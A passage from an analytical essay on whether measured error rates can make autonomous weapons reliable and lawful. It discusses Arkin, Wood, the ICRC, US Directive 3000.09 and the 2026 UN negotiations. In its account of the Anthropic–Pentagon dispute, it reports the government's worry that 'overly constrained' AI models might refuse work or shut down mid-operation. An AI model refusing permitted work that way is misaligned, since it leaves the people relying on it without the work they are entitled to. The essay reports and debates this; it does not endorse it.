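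The comparison also depends on which human the machine replaces. Unlike an angry infantryman searching houses, a person watching a loitering munition's video feed from a safe distance has no need to shoot in self-defence, so a machine's lack of fear is less of an advantage. Fear can also influence the machine's settings, because commanders who are afraid for their pilots have a reason to accept a lower threshold, even though more lorry drivers would be killed.

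Removing emotion may also remove restraint. Arkin cites a study of American troops in the Second World War in which only 15 per cent of 400 men had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had the chance to. Historians have challenged these figures, but if they are even roughly right, many people hesitate to kill, and a weapon without anger would also lack that hesitation.

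In a later paper, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin argued more cautiously that machines could eventually follow the law of war better than people do, "but not soon and not easily". He thought there might even be a moral duty to use them if they did. Meanwhile, he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, and opposed an outright ban as premature. His laboratory had tested only a prototype in simulation, with software meant to block strikes that broke written rules.

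Arkin expected such machines to work first in narrow situations in wars between states, not in the counterinsurgencies of the time. This weakens his use of the survey, which comes from the counterinsurgency in Iraq, where troops had trouble telling fighters from residents.

### Anderson and Waxman's case against a ban

The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman reached a similar position when considering regulation in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They expected militaries to automate weapons one function at a time, which would make it hard to define in a treaty when a weapon became illegal. They also argued that a ban could do humanitarian harm if some of these weapons turned out to harm fewer civilians than the alternatives, because it would keep those alternatives in use.

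Anderson and Waxman regarded whether a machine could distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones well enough as a question about technology that nobody could settle in advance. They treated the objection that a machine should never decide to kill as a matter of principle, which a person accepts or rejects regardless of test results. Some critics worry that no individual could be held criminally responsible for a machine's mistake. Anderson and Waxman replied that insisting on such accountability might block weapons that would reduce harm.

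They wanted states to apply the existing rules through weapons reviews and to develop common standards as experience grew. They did not propose that outperforming soldiers should be enough. This makes their position easier to defend than a bare comparison of error rates, but they did not specify how well a weapon must perform to pass a review.

### How often people get it wrong

People misidentify targets. Larry Lewis, an analyst who reviewed civilian casualties in American operations in Afghanistan, found that misidentification was one of the main causes. Troops or aircrews mistook civilians for fighters and then hit what they were aiming at. More accurate missiles do not help in such cases. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, American drone operators followed an aid worker's car for hours but still mistook him for an Islamic State bomber. They struck with a precise weapon and killed ten civilians,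 seven of them children. The US military later admitted the mistake.

This supports the claim that there is room for improvement, but it does not establish the human error rate. A review that starts from known civilian casualties can show what share of them came from misidentification, but calculating an error rate also requires counting the attacks that went right and the mistakes nobody discovered. Forces often have poor information about both, especially after air strikes in places their troops never reach.

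Testers could compare human crews and the software directly by giving both the same recorded sensor data and time limit, then counting the errors of each. This is feasible for air-defence vehicles, because investigators can usually establish afterwards what the vehicle was. It is harder when the question is whether a man with a shovel was burying a bomb, and harder still when the experts who would supply the correct answers disagree.

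### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute between the US Department of Defense and one of its suppliers turned partly on whether today's AI would pass such a test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had refused to let the department use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On 26 February its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave the company's reasons. (The Trump administration has renamed the department the Department of War.)

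He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that frontier AI systems, the most advanced general models, are "simply not reliable enough" to power them today. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making these systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

Arkin and Amodei therefore reach opposite conclusions, but they don't strictly contradict each other, because Arkin was predicting what purpose-built robots would eventually do in narrow situations and Amodei was describing general-purpose models in 2026. Amodei gave neither an error rate nor a threshold for acceptable reliability, so nobody outside the company could tell from his statement when a model had become reliable enough.

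Separately, Amodei wrote that without proper oversight these weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day, and that the guardrails they need do not yet exist. It is unclear whether a low enough error rate would resolve this concern. The phrase "without proper oversight" suggests that he wanted human supervision as well as better models. His description of soldiers was also very different from that of Arkin, who thought it unrealistic to expect ordinary people to follow the law of war amid the horror of battle.

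The Pentagon presented the dispute as one about who makes military decisions. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on X on 26 February, the day of Amodei's statement, that the department did not want AI weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*. He said the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*, pointed out that the dispute could rest on how each side defined "autonomous". A commander who activates the loitering munition is involved, but nobody approves the strike, so the munition could have the human involvement Parnell referred to and still be an autonomous weapon under the department's own definition.

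Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, responded to Amodei's statement by calling him a liar with a "God complex", as Nolan reported. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he said on a podcast in March that the military was developing procedures to allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. He imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, when a human operator might be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at. He argued that an automatic response would carry little risk because the interception would happen in space. He also described a laser shooting down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

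These examples fit the performance view well. Where a person has no time to do the job, even a mediocre machine may do better, and a false alarm in empty space will probably kill nobody. But the examples do not show that a machine would do better than a person at finding vehicles among villages. Michael said Anthropic had offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, but that he could not list every use the military might need over the next twenty years. Anthropic disputed parts of his account. Whatever the company offered, a permission covering all lawful uses leaves the department to decide whether a model is reliable enough for each one.

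In March the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, which led to two court cases. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority accepted the department's concern that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail.

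Each side used the models' unreliability as an argument against the other. Anthropic feared that its models would attack the wrong target, while the government feared that they would refuse to work when needed. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box". They took this as a reason the department might distrust the supplier. The same qualities would also be a reason not to let the model choose targets.

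A spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department has since stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. A rehearing would concern the defence secretary's powers and Anthropic's rights, so it is unlikely to settle whether frontier AI is reliable enough for weapons.

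### A lower average and an unlawful attack

Suppose someone ran the comparison and found that munitions with a human operator hit the wrong object in 5 per cent of strikes everywhere, while the autonomous version did so in 1 per cent of strikes in open country and 20 per cent beside a container port. If nine strikes in ten take place in open country and the rest beside the port, the autonomous version's overall rate is 2.9 per cent, well below the human figure. Switching the whole force to it would reduce the total number of wrong strikes but quadruple the number beside the port.

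A commander at the port could not justify a launch by citing the 2.9 per cent figure. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to each attack, and at the port the commander should expect one strike in five to go wrong. If a munition with a human operator is available and would serve the same purpose, the duty of precautions favours using it. Harm avoided in other attacks does not count in the commander's favour, just as a soldier gains no right to shoot a civilian by having spared others.

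Defenders of the performance view can reasonably reply that testers should measure error rates separately for each setting, and that the machine should be used only where it does better. This would keep the gain in open country and avoid the loss at the port. But separate error rates don't help with the air-defence vehicle parked under an apartment block. A strike there that kills thirty residents still counts as a success unless the testers have first decided that the expected deaths were excessive.

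Some defenders would go further and argue that the purpose of the law is to reduce suffering, so states should change a rule if doing so would mean fewer deaths. That is a serious moral position, but it is an argument for changing the law, and a commander has to follow the law as it is.

### Lavender and the 90 per cent

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli army had relied on an average accuracy rate when using Lavender, an AI system that marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. According to six Israeli intelligence officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the list. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

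The Israeli military disputes this account. It denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said the database was not a list of people whom forces could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

On either account, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. It gave information to people, who approved the targets and carried out the strikes. It is still a useful test of the performance view, because an autonomous weapon built on the same kind of list would raise the same questions, with no person checking the targets.

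If the reported figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not affiliated with Hamas. The others were not necessarily all lawful targets, since Hamas also ran a civilian government and a person can be affiliated with it without fighting. The figure also leaves out people near the target. The magazine's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, who was often at home with his family. Even a list without errors would not have made such strikes proportionate.

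A defender might reply that analysts working without Lavender could have been wrong 15 per cent of the time, which would make the system an improvement by Arkin's measure. But the army did not have to choose between the software alone and the analysts alone. If another hour on each name would have caught half of the mistakes, the legal question is whether that hour was feasible, which an error rate of 10 per cent does not show.

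### What counts as a reasonable error

Every army already accepts some error, and the law does not treat each mistaken attack as a crime. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, devastating northern Norway during a retreat. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him, and the judges considered the situation as it had appeared to him at the time. Under the test in the Galić judgment, though, an honest belief must also be reasonable.

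A mistake is easier to excuse if the attacker made the feasible checks and the evidence still pointed to a lawful target. No treaty specifies how strong the evidence must be. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after the attacker has assessed the available information. It is debatable whether a one-in-ten chance of error is substantial, and the answer may depend on how easily someone could reduce it.

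Knowing the error rate can strengthen or weaken a commander's claim to have acted reasonably. A commander who has seen good test results for similar conditions has better grounds for trusting the munition than one who has seen none. But known errors are foreseeable, and software can repeat them in a way that soldiers usually don't. If one gunner mistakes a crane lorry for a launcher, another may not, whereas every munition with the same classifier may make the same mistake. A commander who keeps launching them near crane lorries after reports of the first few mistaken strikes will struggle to defend the next one as reasonable.

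## The view that a weapon is reliable only for a given task, user and setting

The same loitering munition wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of the other objects on a country road and 4 per cent of those beside a container port. A defender of measured performance would record a separate error rate for each place. The philosopher Nathan Wood goes further in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), arguing that a weapon has no reliability in itself and that people should instead ask whether it is reliable for some task X when a particular user Y uses it.

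Wood is responding to a common argument against autonomous weapons. Critics doubt that such weapons can reliably tell active combatants from civilians, or from combatants who are wounded or surrendering, and conclude that attacks with them would be indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. Wood accepts that poor reliability restricts where and how a force may use a weapon, but denies that it can rule out a whole class of weapons for every task.

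### The rifle, the dog and the missile

Wood's first example is a rifle whose reliability is measured only by how often it jams. It may rarely jam in a laboratory, but it will jam more often in a temperate forest, still more in a tropical forest or a swamp, and most in a sandy desert. A sandstorm can make a reliable weapon unreliable within an hour. Armies also buy specialised equipment that performs worse than general-purpose equipment on average but better in one environment. A single reliability score from 0 to 1 would not show these differences between environments.

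The user matters too. A trained marine keeps sand out of the rifle and clears the breech, and so may achieve more with it in a desert than an untrained person would in a laboratory. Wood argues that nobody can call a system reliable for a job without being able to predict what it will do, and that some people predict better than others. A dog's owner, for example, can often predict what the dog will do when a stranger can't. He concludes that reliability depends on the user at least to the extent that predictability does.

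This step proves less than it seems to, because the marine's care makes the rifle jam less, whereas a commander cannot improve the munition's classifier in flight. If the classifier mistakes one crane lorry in ten for a launcher, it will do so whether the commander is an expert or a beginner. An expert can avoid the error by launching somewhere without crane lorries, but only if someone has found the weakness and told the commander about it.

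Wood gives the example of an anti-radiation missile that generally locks onto the strongest radio source in its field of view and cannot distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one. If a force fires it where both are transmitting and it destroys the civilian one, Wood calls this "predictable misbehavior" and blames the user's negligence. That is persuasive for a missile that follows a simple rule, but a learned classifier has no such rule. Its makers may know that it confuses crane lorries with launchers because they happened to test crane lorries, yet have no idea how it would classify a fairground ride on a trailer. If a munition using the classifier attacks the ride, it is much harder to call the commander negligent, because nobody could have given a warning.

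Wood responds to a similar worry by arguing that assault dogs and human soldiers are also opaque but can still be highly reliable. This is true, but a handler learns from long experience with one dog and can usually call it back.

Wood also rejects the direct comparison between machine and soldier that Arkin relied on. A robot rifleman would need at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist, as well as people to transport it and run its communications, and their competence affects how well it works. He would therefore compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones. A fair trial would give two complete units the same mission and count every error, including a badly drawn search area or the wrong target profile. The trial would be expensive, and its results would apply only to units with similar training.

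### A law that binds people

The US legal position fits Wood's argument well. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* states that the duties of distinction and proportionality bind persons, and that the law does not require a weapon to make legal determinations.

On this view, the munition only matches objects to its profile. The commander has already decided that, in this area and for the next two hours, whatever matches will be a lawful target and the expected civilian harm will not be excessive. The munition is reliable if it matches objects dependably enough for that decision to be sound.

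This avoids the question of whether software could understand a word like "excessive", and it leaves a person answerable for the attack. The premise is not very controversial. The ICRC shares it but derives much stricter limits from it. The practical difficulty is that the necessary knowledge is split among several people. An engineer who knows how the classifier fails has probably never seen the valley where the munition will fly, and the commander who knows the valley may know little about the classifier.

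The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik tried to make the commander's part more precise in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022). He divided human control into awareness, weaponeering, context control, prediction and accountability. Roughly, the person using the weapon has to know its limitations, choose it and set it up to suit the target, restrict the circumstances in which it operates, foresee what it will do and answer for the result.

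### Limits on the munition

Restricting the circumstances of use can matter more than improving the classifier. Suppose that in two hours the munition examines 400 other objects on country roads and 50 beside a container port in one corner of its search area. At the error rates above, it would raise 0.8 false alarms on the roads and 2 at the port if it kept flying after each one. It has only one warhead, so unless it found a real launcher early, it would probably hit something else. The table adds one limit at a time. The last row assumes that also requiring a military radar signal in the profile removes nine out of ten of the remaining false alarms.

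| Limits | Other objects examined | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours over the whole area | 450 | 2.8 |
| Port excluded | 400 | 0.8 |
| Port excluded, half an hour | 100 | 0.2 |
| Port excluded, half an hour, radar signal required | 100 | 0.02 |

In these invented figures, the same classifier goes from almost three expected false alarms per flight to one in fifty flights. The munition is hopeless for the task in the first row but might be acceptable for the task in the last, which is the best argument for Wood's way of speaking.

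Each limit has a price. In half an hour the munition can search only part of the area. Crews who know that it looks for radar signals will switch their radars off, and an enemy who learns that the port is excluded has a good reason to park launchers there. (Doing so would endanger the dock workers, and the law obliges defenders to avoid this where feasible.)

The ability to abort instead corrects a mistake after the classifier has made it. It requires a working link, an operator who is paying attention and enough time between the match and the impact. Designers can also make the munition fly home whenever it loses the link. But then the enemy can defeat every munition by jamming its link, so a force facing heavy jamming will want to remove this safeguard.

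### Directive 3000.09

In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 makes many of these limits official policy. The department issued it in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. In February 2026, OpenAI published terms from its contract with the department, and they still cite the 2023 version.

The directive requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike. Developers must test the hardware and software and show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. It must also be robust enough to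 minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a similar group must approve it again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, such as operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles and do not select people as targets. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The munition searches for targets without a supervising operator, so it would need both approvals or a waiver.

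The rule on time and area is the easiest to check. Testers can fly the munition a hundred times and count how often it leaves its search area or keeps searching after two hours, much as inspectors can count mines that fail to destroy themselves. But the directive gives no acceptable failure rate for this rule or for wrong strikes. Officials can set one for each weapon, as they should on Wood's view, but outsiders generally cannot see what rate they chose or whether the weapon met it.

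### What a weapons review can certify

A legal review is separate from these approvals. For an ordinary rifle, reviewers mainly ask what the bullet does to a body and whether the rifle shoots straight, and they leave the choice of target to the soldier. The Australian lawyer Damian Copeland argues in *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this division no longer works when a weapon takes over functions that the law of war regulates. If software sorts targets from everything else, reviewers also have to examine how it does this.

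Reviewers who follow this approach could certify the munition as lawful for a defined task, such as attacking mobile air-defence vehicles in open country for up to half an hour, with the port excluded. They could not certify that a particular launch will be proportionate, because that depends on the circumstances on the day. Kwik's book *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies* (2024) covers this later stage and the legal duties of the person who deploys the weapon.

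The conditions in a review protect civilians only if they reach the commander in a usable form. A commander who reads that the classifier mistook one crane lorry in ten for a launcher knows to keep the weapon away from the port, but could not learn this from a certificate of compliance.

Modifications to a weapon raise a further problem. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Britain proposed during UN talks in 2026 that states review any modification with a "material impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Retraining the classifier to recognise crane lorries would probably qualify, since it could also change the results for every other vehicle. A larger battery that doubled the flight time might qualify too, because it would expose the unchanged classifier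 to twice as many objects.

Ukraine's delegate pointed out at the same meeting that some parties to Additional Protocol I have no review procedures, while some states outside it have effective ones.

### "Reliable" in the Geneva negotiations

The same talks included a long argument over whether an international text should require reliability. They were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that includes the mine protocol. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains.

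From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts led by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch had to draft elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes a two-tier approach that would ban weapons that cannot be used lawfully and place limits on all others. The wording on reliability was part of those limits.

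The experts worked from a draft, known as the rolling text, that in den Bosch kept revising. An earlier version required the effects of a weapon to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". That phrase was gone by January 2026. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that in den Bosch presented his team's latest changes to observers on 28 January. The text that states discussed in March referred to effects being adequately understood. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed this, but argued that understanding a weapon's effects depends on predictability, reliability and traceability.

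According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, in den Bosch circulated a draft final report on 7 July. Paragraph 40(c) restored the requirements of predictability and reliability, and the experts disagreed about them as soon as they met again at the end of August. Ukraine's delegate called the paragraph "ordinary common sense", because any responsible commander wants a reliable weapon. Peru also wanted to keep the requirements. The United Arab Emirates and others questioned what standard they set, and France, Australia, Singapore and Britain wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently".

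Australia gave the clearest reason for adding a qualifier. Its delegate said that the terms have separate technical meanings, and that what matters is whether a weapon is predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to keep its functioning and effects lawful. This is close to Wood's position, because how much is enough depends on who is judging and what they plan to do. The standard would also be difficult to verify, since two states could reach opposite conclusions about the same munition and both claim to have applied it. Leaving out the qualifier would not have solved this, because "reliable" taken literally means that a weapon never fails, and on any looser reading someone still has to decide how reliable it must be.

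Britain added that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. It was particularly unhappy with "traceable", which might suggest that an attack can be traced to a responsible person. Engineers generally use the word to mean that a system's data and the logic behind its outputs can be reconstructed.

On 3 September, in den Bosch presented a revised draft, with the disputed passage now in paragraph 39. He kept the terms and added explanations, but acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed in the law of war. The earlier draft had called on states to ensure an understanding of the weapon. He thought this was hard to guarantee, so the new version asked them to ensure that the weapon "can be understood", according to the United Nations transcript. That afternoon, Peru welcomed the reliability requirement, while Chile regretted that explainability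 no longer had the same standing as the other terms, according to another United Nations transcript.

The word "reliable" was gone from the text the next day. The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September, after in den Bosch had stopped the clock to gain time. Human Rights Watch found that the final version no longer referred to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, to design and development, or to ethical considerations. It blamed certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. Presenting the report a week later, in den Bosch said its risk measures were based on a requirement that the "use and anticipated effects" of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. At the same meeting,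 Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

Reliability and understanding are different requirements. A munition that hits the wrong object in one out of five strikes beside a port can still be understood if the manufacturer publishes that error rate. Cutting the phrase did not make any unlawful attack lawful, since the existing duties still apply, but states lost wording on which they could later have built a performance standard. "Can be understood" also doesn't specify who must understand the weapon. It might be enough that the manufacturer's engineers could explain it, even if the commander could not.

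The report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. Several governments interpret this loosely. Russia said that states should choose their own forms and methods of control. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye said that the text does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

In den Bosch also clarified how the definition treats a limited list of targets. If officers single out a particular enemy formation, that counts as people choosing a specific group of targets. If they choose only a category, such as air-defence vehicles, and the weapon picks out the individual objects, it remains within the definition. A narrow profile may therefore make the loitering munition more reliable without taking it outside any future rules.

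The Review Conference in November was supposed to decide what to do with the report. By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, and 70 of them were parties to the Convention, a majority but far from consensus. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

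Anews reported that on 21 November the conference gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Wood would presumably ask to whom and in which setting these weapons are unpredictable.

### When the judgement is out of date

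The commander makes a judgement before launch, and the facts behind it can change before the strike. If a launcher in open country has a 10 per cent chance of moving in among houses in any hour, the chance that it does so is under 3 per cent over fifteen minutes, 19 per cent over two hours and 92 per cent over a day. An assessment based on the launcher being in open country is therefore reasonably safe for a fifteen-minute flight but almost worthless for a day-long one.

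Defenders can reply that the commander should include such movements in the assessment. If a strike among the houses would kill thirty people and a strike in open country nobody, a two-hour flight that ends in a strike at the last minute would kill about six people on average. But it is doubtful that the commander may simply weigh six deaths against the value of the launcher. Six is the average of a likely outcome in which nobody dies and a less likely one in which thirty people do, and the commander might have refused to approve the second on seeing it. The ICRC's demand that the user be satisfied about every foreseeable strike also rules out relying on the average.

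Ordinary weapons also leave a gap between decision and impact. A cruise missile can fly for an hour or more, and a family may enter the target building in the meantime. The law tolerates this gap, and defenders of autonomous weapons see the munition as simply having a longer one. The comparison is fair for time but not for place, because the officer who launched the cruise missile had to examine only one building and its surroundings.

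Wood proposes choosing settings in which little can change. He imagines autonomous drones clearing an enemy trench, with tight limits on area and time. Gunners shelling a purely military trench do not have to make new judgements while firing, so he argues that a force sending drones into it does not have to either. Surrender is the difficult case because a drone, unlike a shell, may have a camera pointed at a soldier as he raises his hands. If "feasible" precautions depend on the means available, a force whose drones carry cameras may have to take more precautions than the gunners.

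Engineers can also build some of the commander's judgement into the munition as a simple prohibition. It could carry a map and be programmed not to strike within 200 metres of any building. It would then spare the apartment block without weighing anything, because the commander has already decided that no launcher is worth a strike there. This crude rule forbids some lawful attacks, such as one on a launcher beside an empty barn, and it does not protect a column of refugees on an open road, since they are not on the map.

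These measures work best at sea, in deserts and against fixed military positions. Autonomy is most useful to armies where the enemy jams the link and moves its launchers from village to village, but an earlier judgement also goes out of date fastest there. By Wood's own test, the munition may well be unreliable for that task, whoever uses it.

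## The view that reliability cannot replace legal judgement

The munition may be unreliable among the villages because the commander's judgement can go out of date before the strike. Some lawyers and philosophers argue that better software would not be enough to solve this problem, because the law or morality requires something that a low error rate cannot provide.

Two hypothetical machines, neither of which has been built, help to test this claim. The first never misidentifies anything else as an air-defence vehicle, but it checks only what the target is, so it would strike a vehicle under an apartment block as readily as one in a field. The second would strike only when a reasonable commander with the same information would have found the strike lawful.

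Critics often make different objections without separating them. In a statement quoted in the legal scholar John Danaher's *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015), the coalition Stop Killer Robots claimed that letting machines make life-or-death decisions crosses a moral line and that machines would lack the judgement to tell soldiers from civilians. A machine that could tell them apart well enough would refute the second claim but not the first.

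Three distinct arguments support this view. The legal argument is that the law of war requires a person to assess each attack. The responsibility argument is that a person must make any decision to kill and answer for it. The reasons argument is that whoever kills in war should act for the right reasons, which a machine cannot do.

### The ICRC's legal argument

The ICRC position paper is the fullest statement of the legal argument. It does not cover ethical objections or how to hold users to account, so most of its reasoning must depend on the law alone.

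Those who plan or decide upon an attack must determine whether it is lawful. The answer depends on the circumstances and partly on values, and the ICRC holds that no formula can fully replace their judgement. The user of an autonomous weapon has to judge before knowing the target. On this view, they can do so properly only if strict limits keep the possible outcomes few enough for a person to consider.

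Reliability still matters under this view, which doesn't rule out every autonomous weapon. The ICRC wants a target profile that fits the legal definition of a military objective, sensors that detect the right features, software that triggers the strike correctly and a warhead that hits what the software selected. It also requires a user who can understand, predict and explain what the weapon will do. Without such a user, it regards an attack as "tantamount to blind firing", which would seem to hold even for a weapon with an excellent record.

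The paper is less clear about machine learning. The main concerns in its legal analysis are software that keeps changing after activation and swarms whose behaviour a user could forecast only as a range of probabilities. Yet its closing proposals list weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable, without limiting this to software that changes after activation. The munition's classifier stops learning before launch, so the proposals cover it, but the concern about changing software does not clearly apply. A forecast in probabilities cannot by itself disqualify a weapon, since gunners also know only roughly where a shell will land.

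The organisation has changed its emphasis. In 2011 its then president, Jakob Kellenberger, said that a truly autonomous system would need artificial intelligence capable of implementing the law of war, and that building it might be impossible. This made compliance depend on what programmers could achieve. The recent paper puts the duty on people, so better programming alone would not fulfil it.

### Keeping the judgement current

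The ICRC holds that commanders must gather information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. Instructions issued in advance are not enough on their own, because the duty to cancel continues after launch. The ICRC does not say how many minutes may pass between a commander's judgement and a strike.

The map that keeps the munition 200 metres from any building is useful, but the ICRC does not accept that a technical feature by itself fulfils the duty of precautions. If the force could also keep a working link and watch for refugees on the road, it may have to do so. If a weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, the law may require a slower one.

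The commander also has to consider indirect harm if it is reasonably foreseeable, however far away or late it occurs. For instance, damage to a power line can stop a hospital's water pumps. A user who does not know which street the strike will hit can hardly foresee such effects, which is one reason the ICRC is so doubtful about using autonomous weapons in cities.

### Vehicles but not people

The ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, partly because the legal status of these objects rarely changes. They are also easier to recognise. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the sonar signature, shape and course of an enemy submarine, whereas a utility truck full of soldiers may look like one full of fleeing civilians. Objects that become targets through their purpose are even harder to recognise. A bridge may become a military objective because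 enemy forces are about to cross it, but the munition cannot sense their intentions.

The restriction reduces the problem but does not remove it. Destroying an air-defence vehicle must still offer a definite military advantage at the time, and destroying one that its crew abandoned last week may not. A vehicle that is military by nature may also be parked beneath people's homes, so the ICRC would also restrict use to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

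People are a much harder case because their protection can change within seconds and often depends on what they intend. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if he means to sell them, but can be attacked during the theft if he is taking them to help the enemy. Surrender is ambiguous too. Belgium and France are among the states that treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look like one about to shoulder it. A wounded soldier may lie still, or gesture incoherently in pain.

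Swarms of such weapons might strike many people who were already wounded or surrendering and leave no survivors. Depending on the circumstances, this could violate the separate ban on conducting hostilities on the basis that nobody will be spared.

Some of this argument depends on what machines can currently recognise. The thief is also a weaker example than he seems, because a human sentry often would not know his intentions either. In doubtful cases, the presumption of civilian status would lead the sentry to hold fire, and engineers could program a weapon to do the same. The argument is much stronger against a profile that treats anyone carrying a rifle as a target.

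The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which attacking people with autonomous weapons would not carry a significant risk of legal violations. It asks states to ban such attacks, partly on ethical grounds, but does not claim that all of them are already illegal. It cites as precedents the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which left anti-vehicle mines lawful, and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which came before anyone had used them in battle. The table applies the ICRC's proposed rules to the munition.

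| Proposed rule | Effect on the loitering munition |
|---|---|
| Ban weapons whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain | Doubtful, because the classifier uses machine learning |
| Ban weapons that target people directly | Allowed, although a strike would probably kill the crew |
| Attack only military objectives by nature | Air-defence vehicles allowed, requisitioned pickup trucks excluded |
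| Limit the duration and area | Two hours over 100 square kilometres is probably too much |
| Limit the number of engagements | Met, because it has one warhead |
| Use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | Villages and the container port excluded |
| Allow supervision and deactivation as far as feasible | A working link, or otherwise effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation |

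The second row is a problem for the proposal. A crew member who climbs out with raised hands has the same claim to protection as a surrendering infantryman, yet the proposal would still permit a weapon that targets only the vehicle. The other limits make this situation rarer, and an operator with a link to the weapon might see the gesture in time to stop the attack.

A defender of these weapons could defeat the legal argument by showing that the law lets a commander approve strikes by category, without considering each combination of target and place. The treaty does not clearly forbid this, and the ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law requires. The ICRC's view that an attack begins at activation adds little support to the legal argument, because it rests partly on the requirement of human assessment, and anyone who doubts that requirement can also doubt the view.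 The comparison with mines supports the argument more independently, because several rules in Amended Protocol II apply at the time a person lays the mine.

### A decision that someone answers for

In 2009 the philosopher Peter Asaro founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Jürgen Altmann, Robert Sparrow and the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who became the most visible spokesman of the campaign against autonomous weapons. In its mission statement, the committee proposed discussing a ban on these weapons and included the principle that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". Asaro (2012) later argued for this principle on philosophical and legal grounds in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*.

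Like Anderson and Waxman, he separates whether a machine could make these decisions with acceptable results from whether it should make them at all, but he differs from them in firmly holding that it should not.

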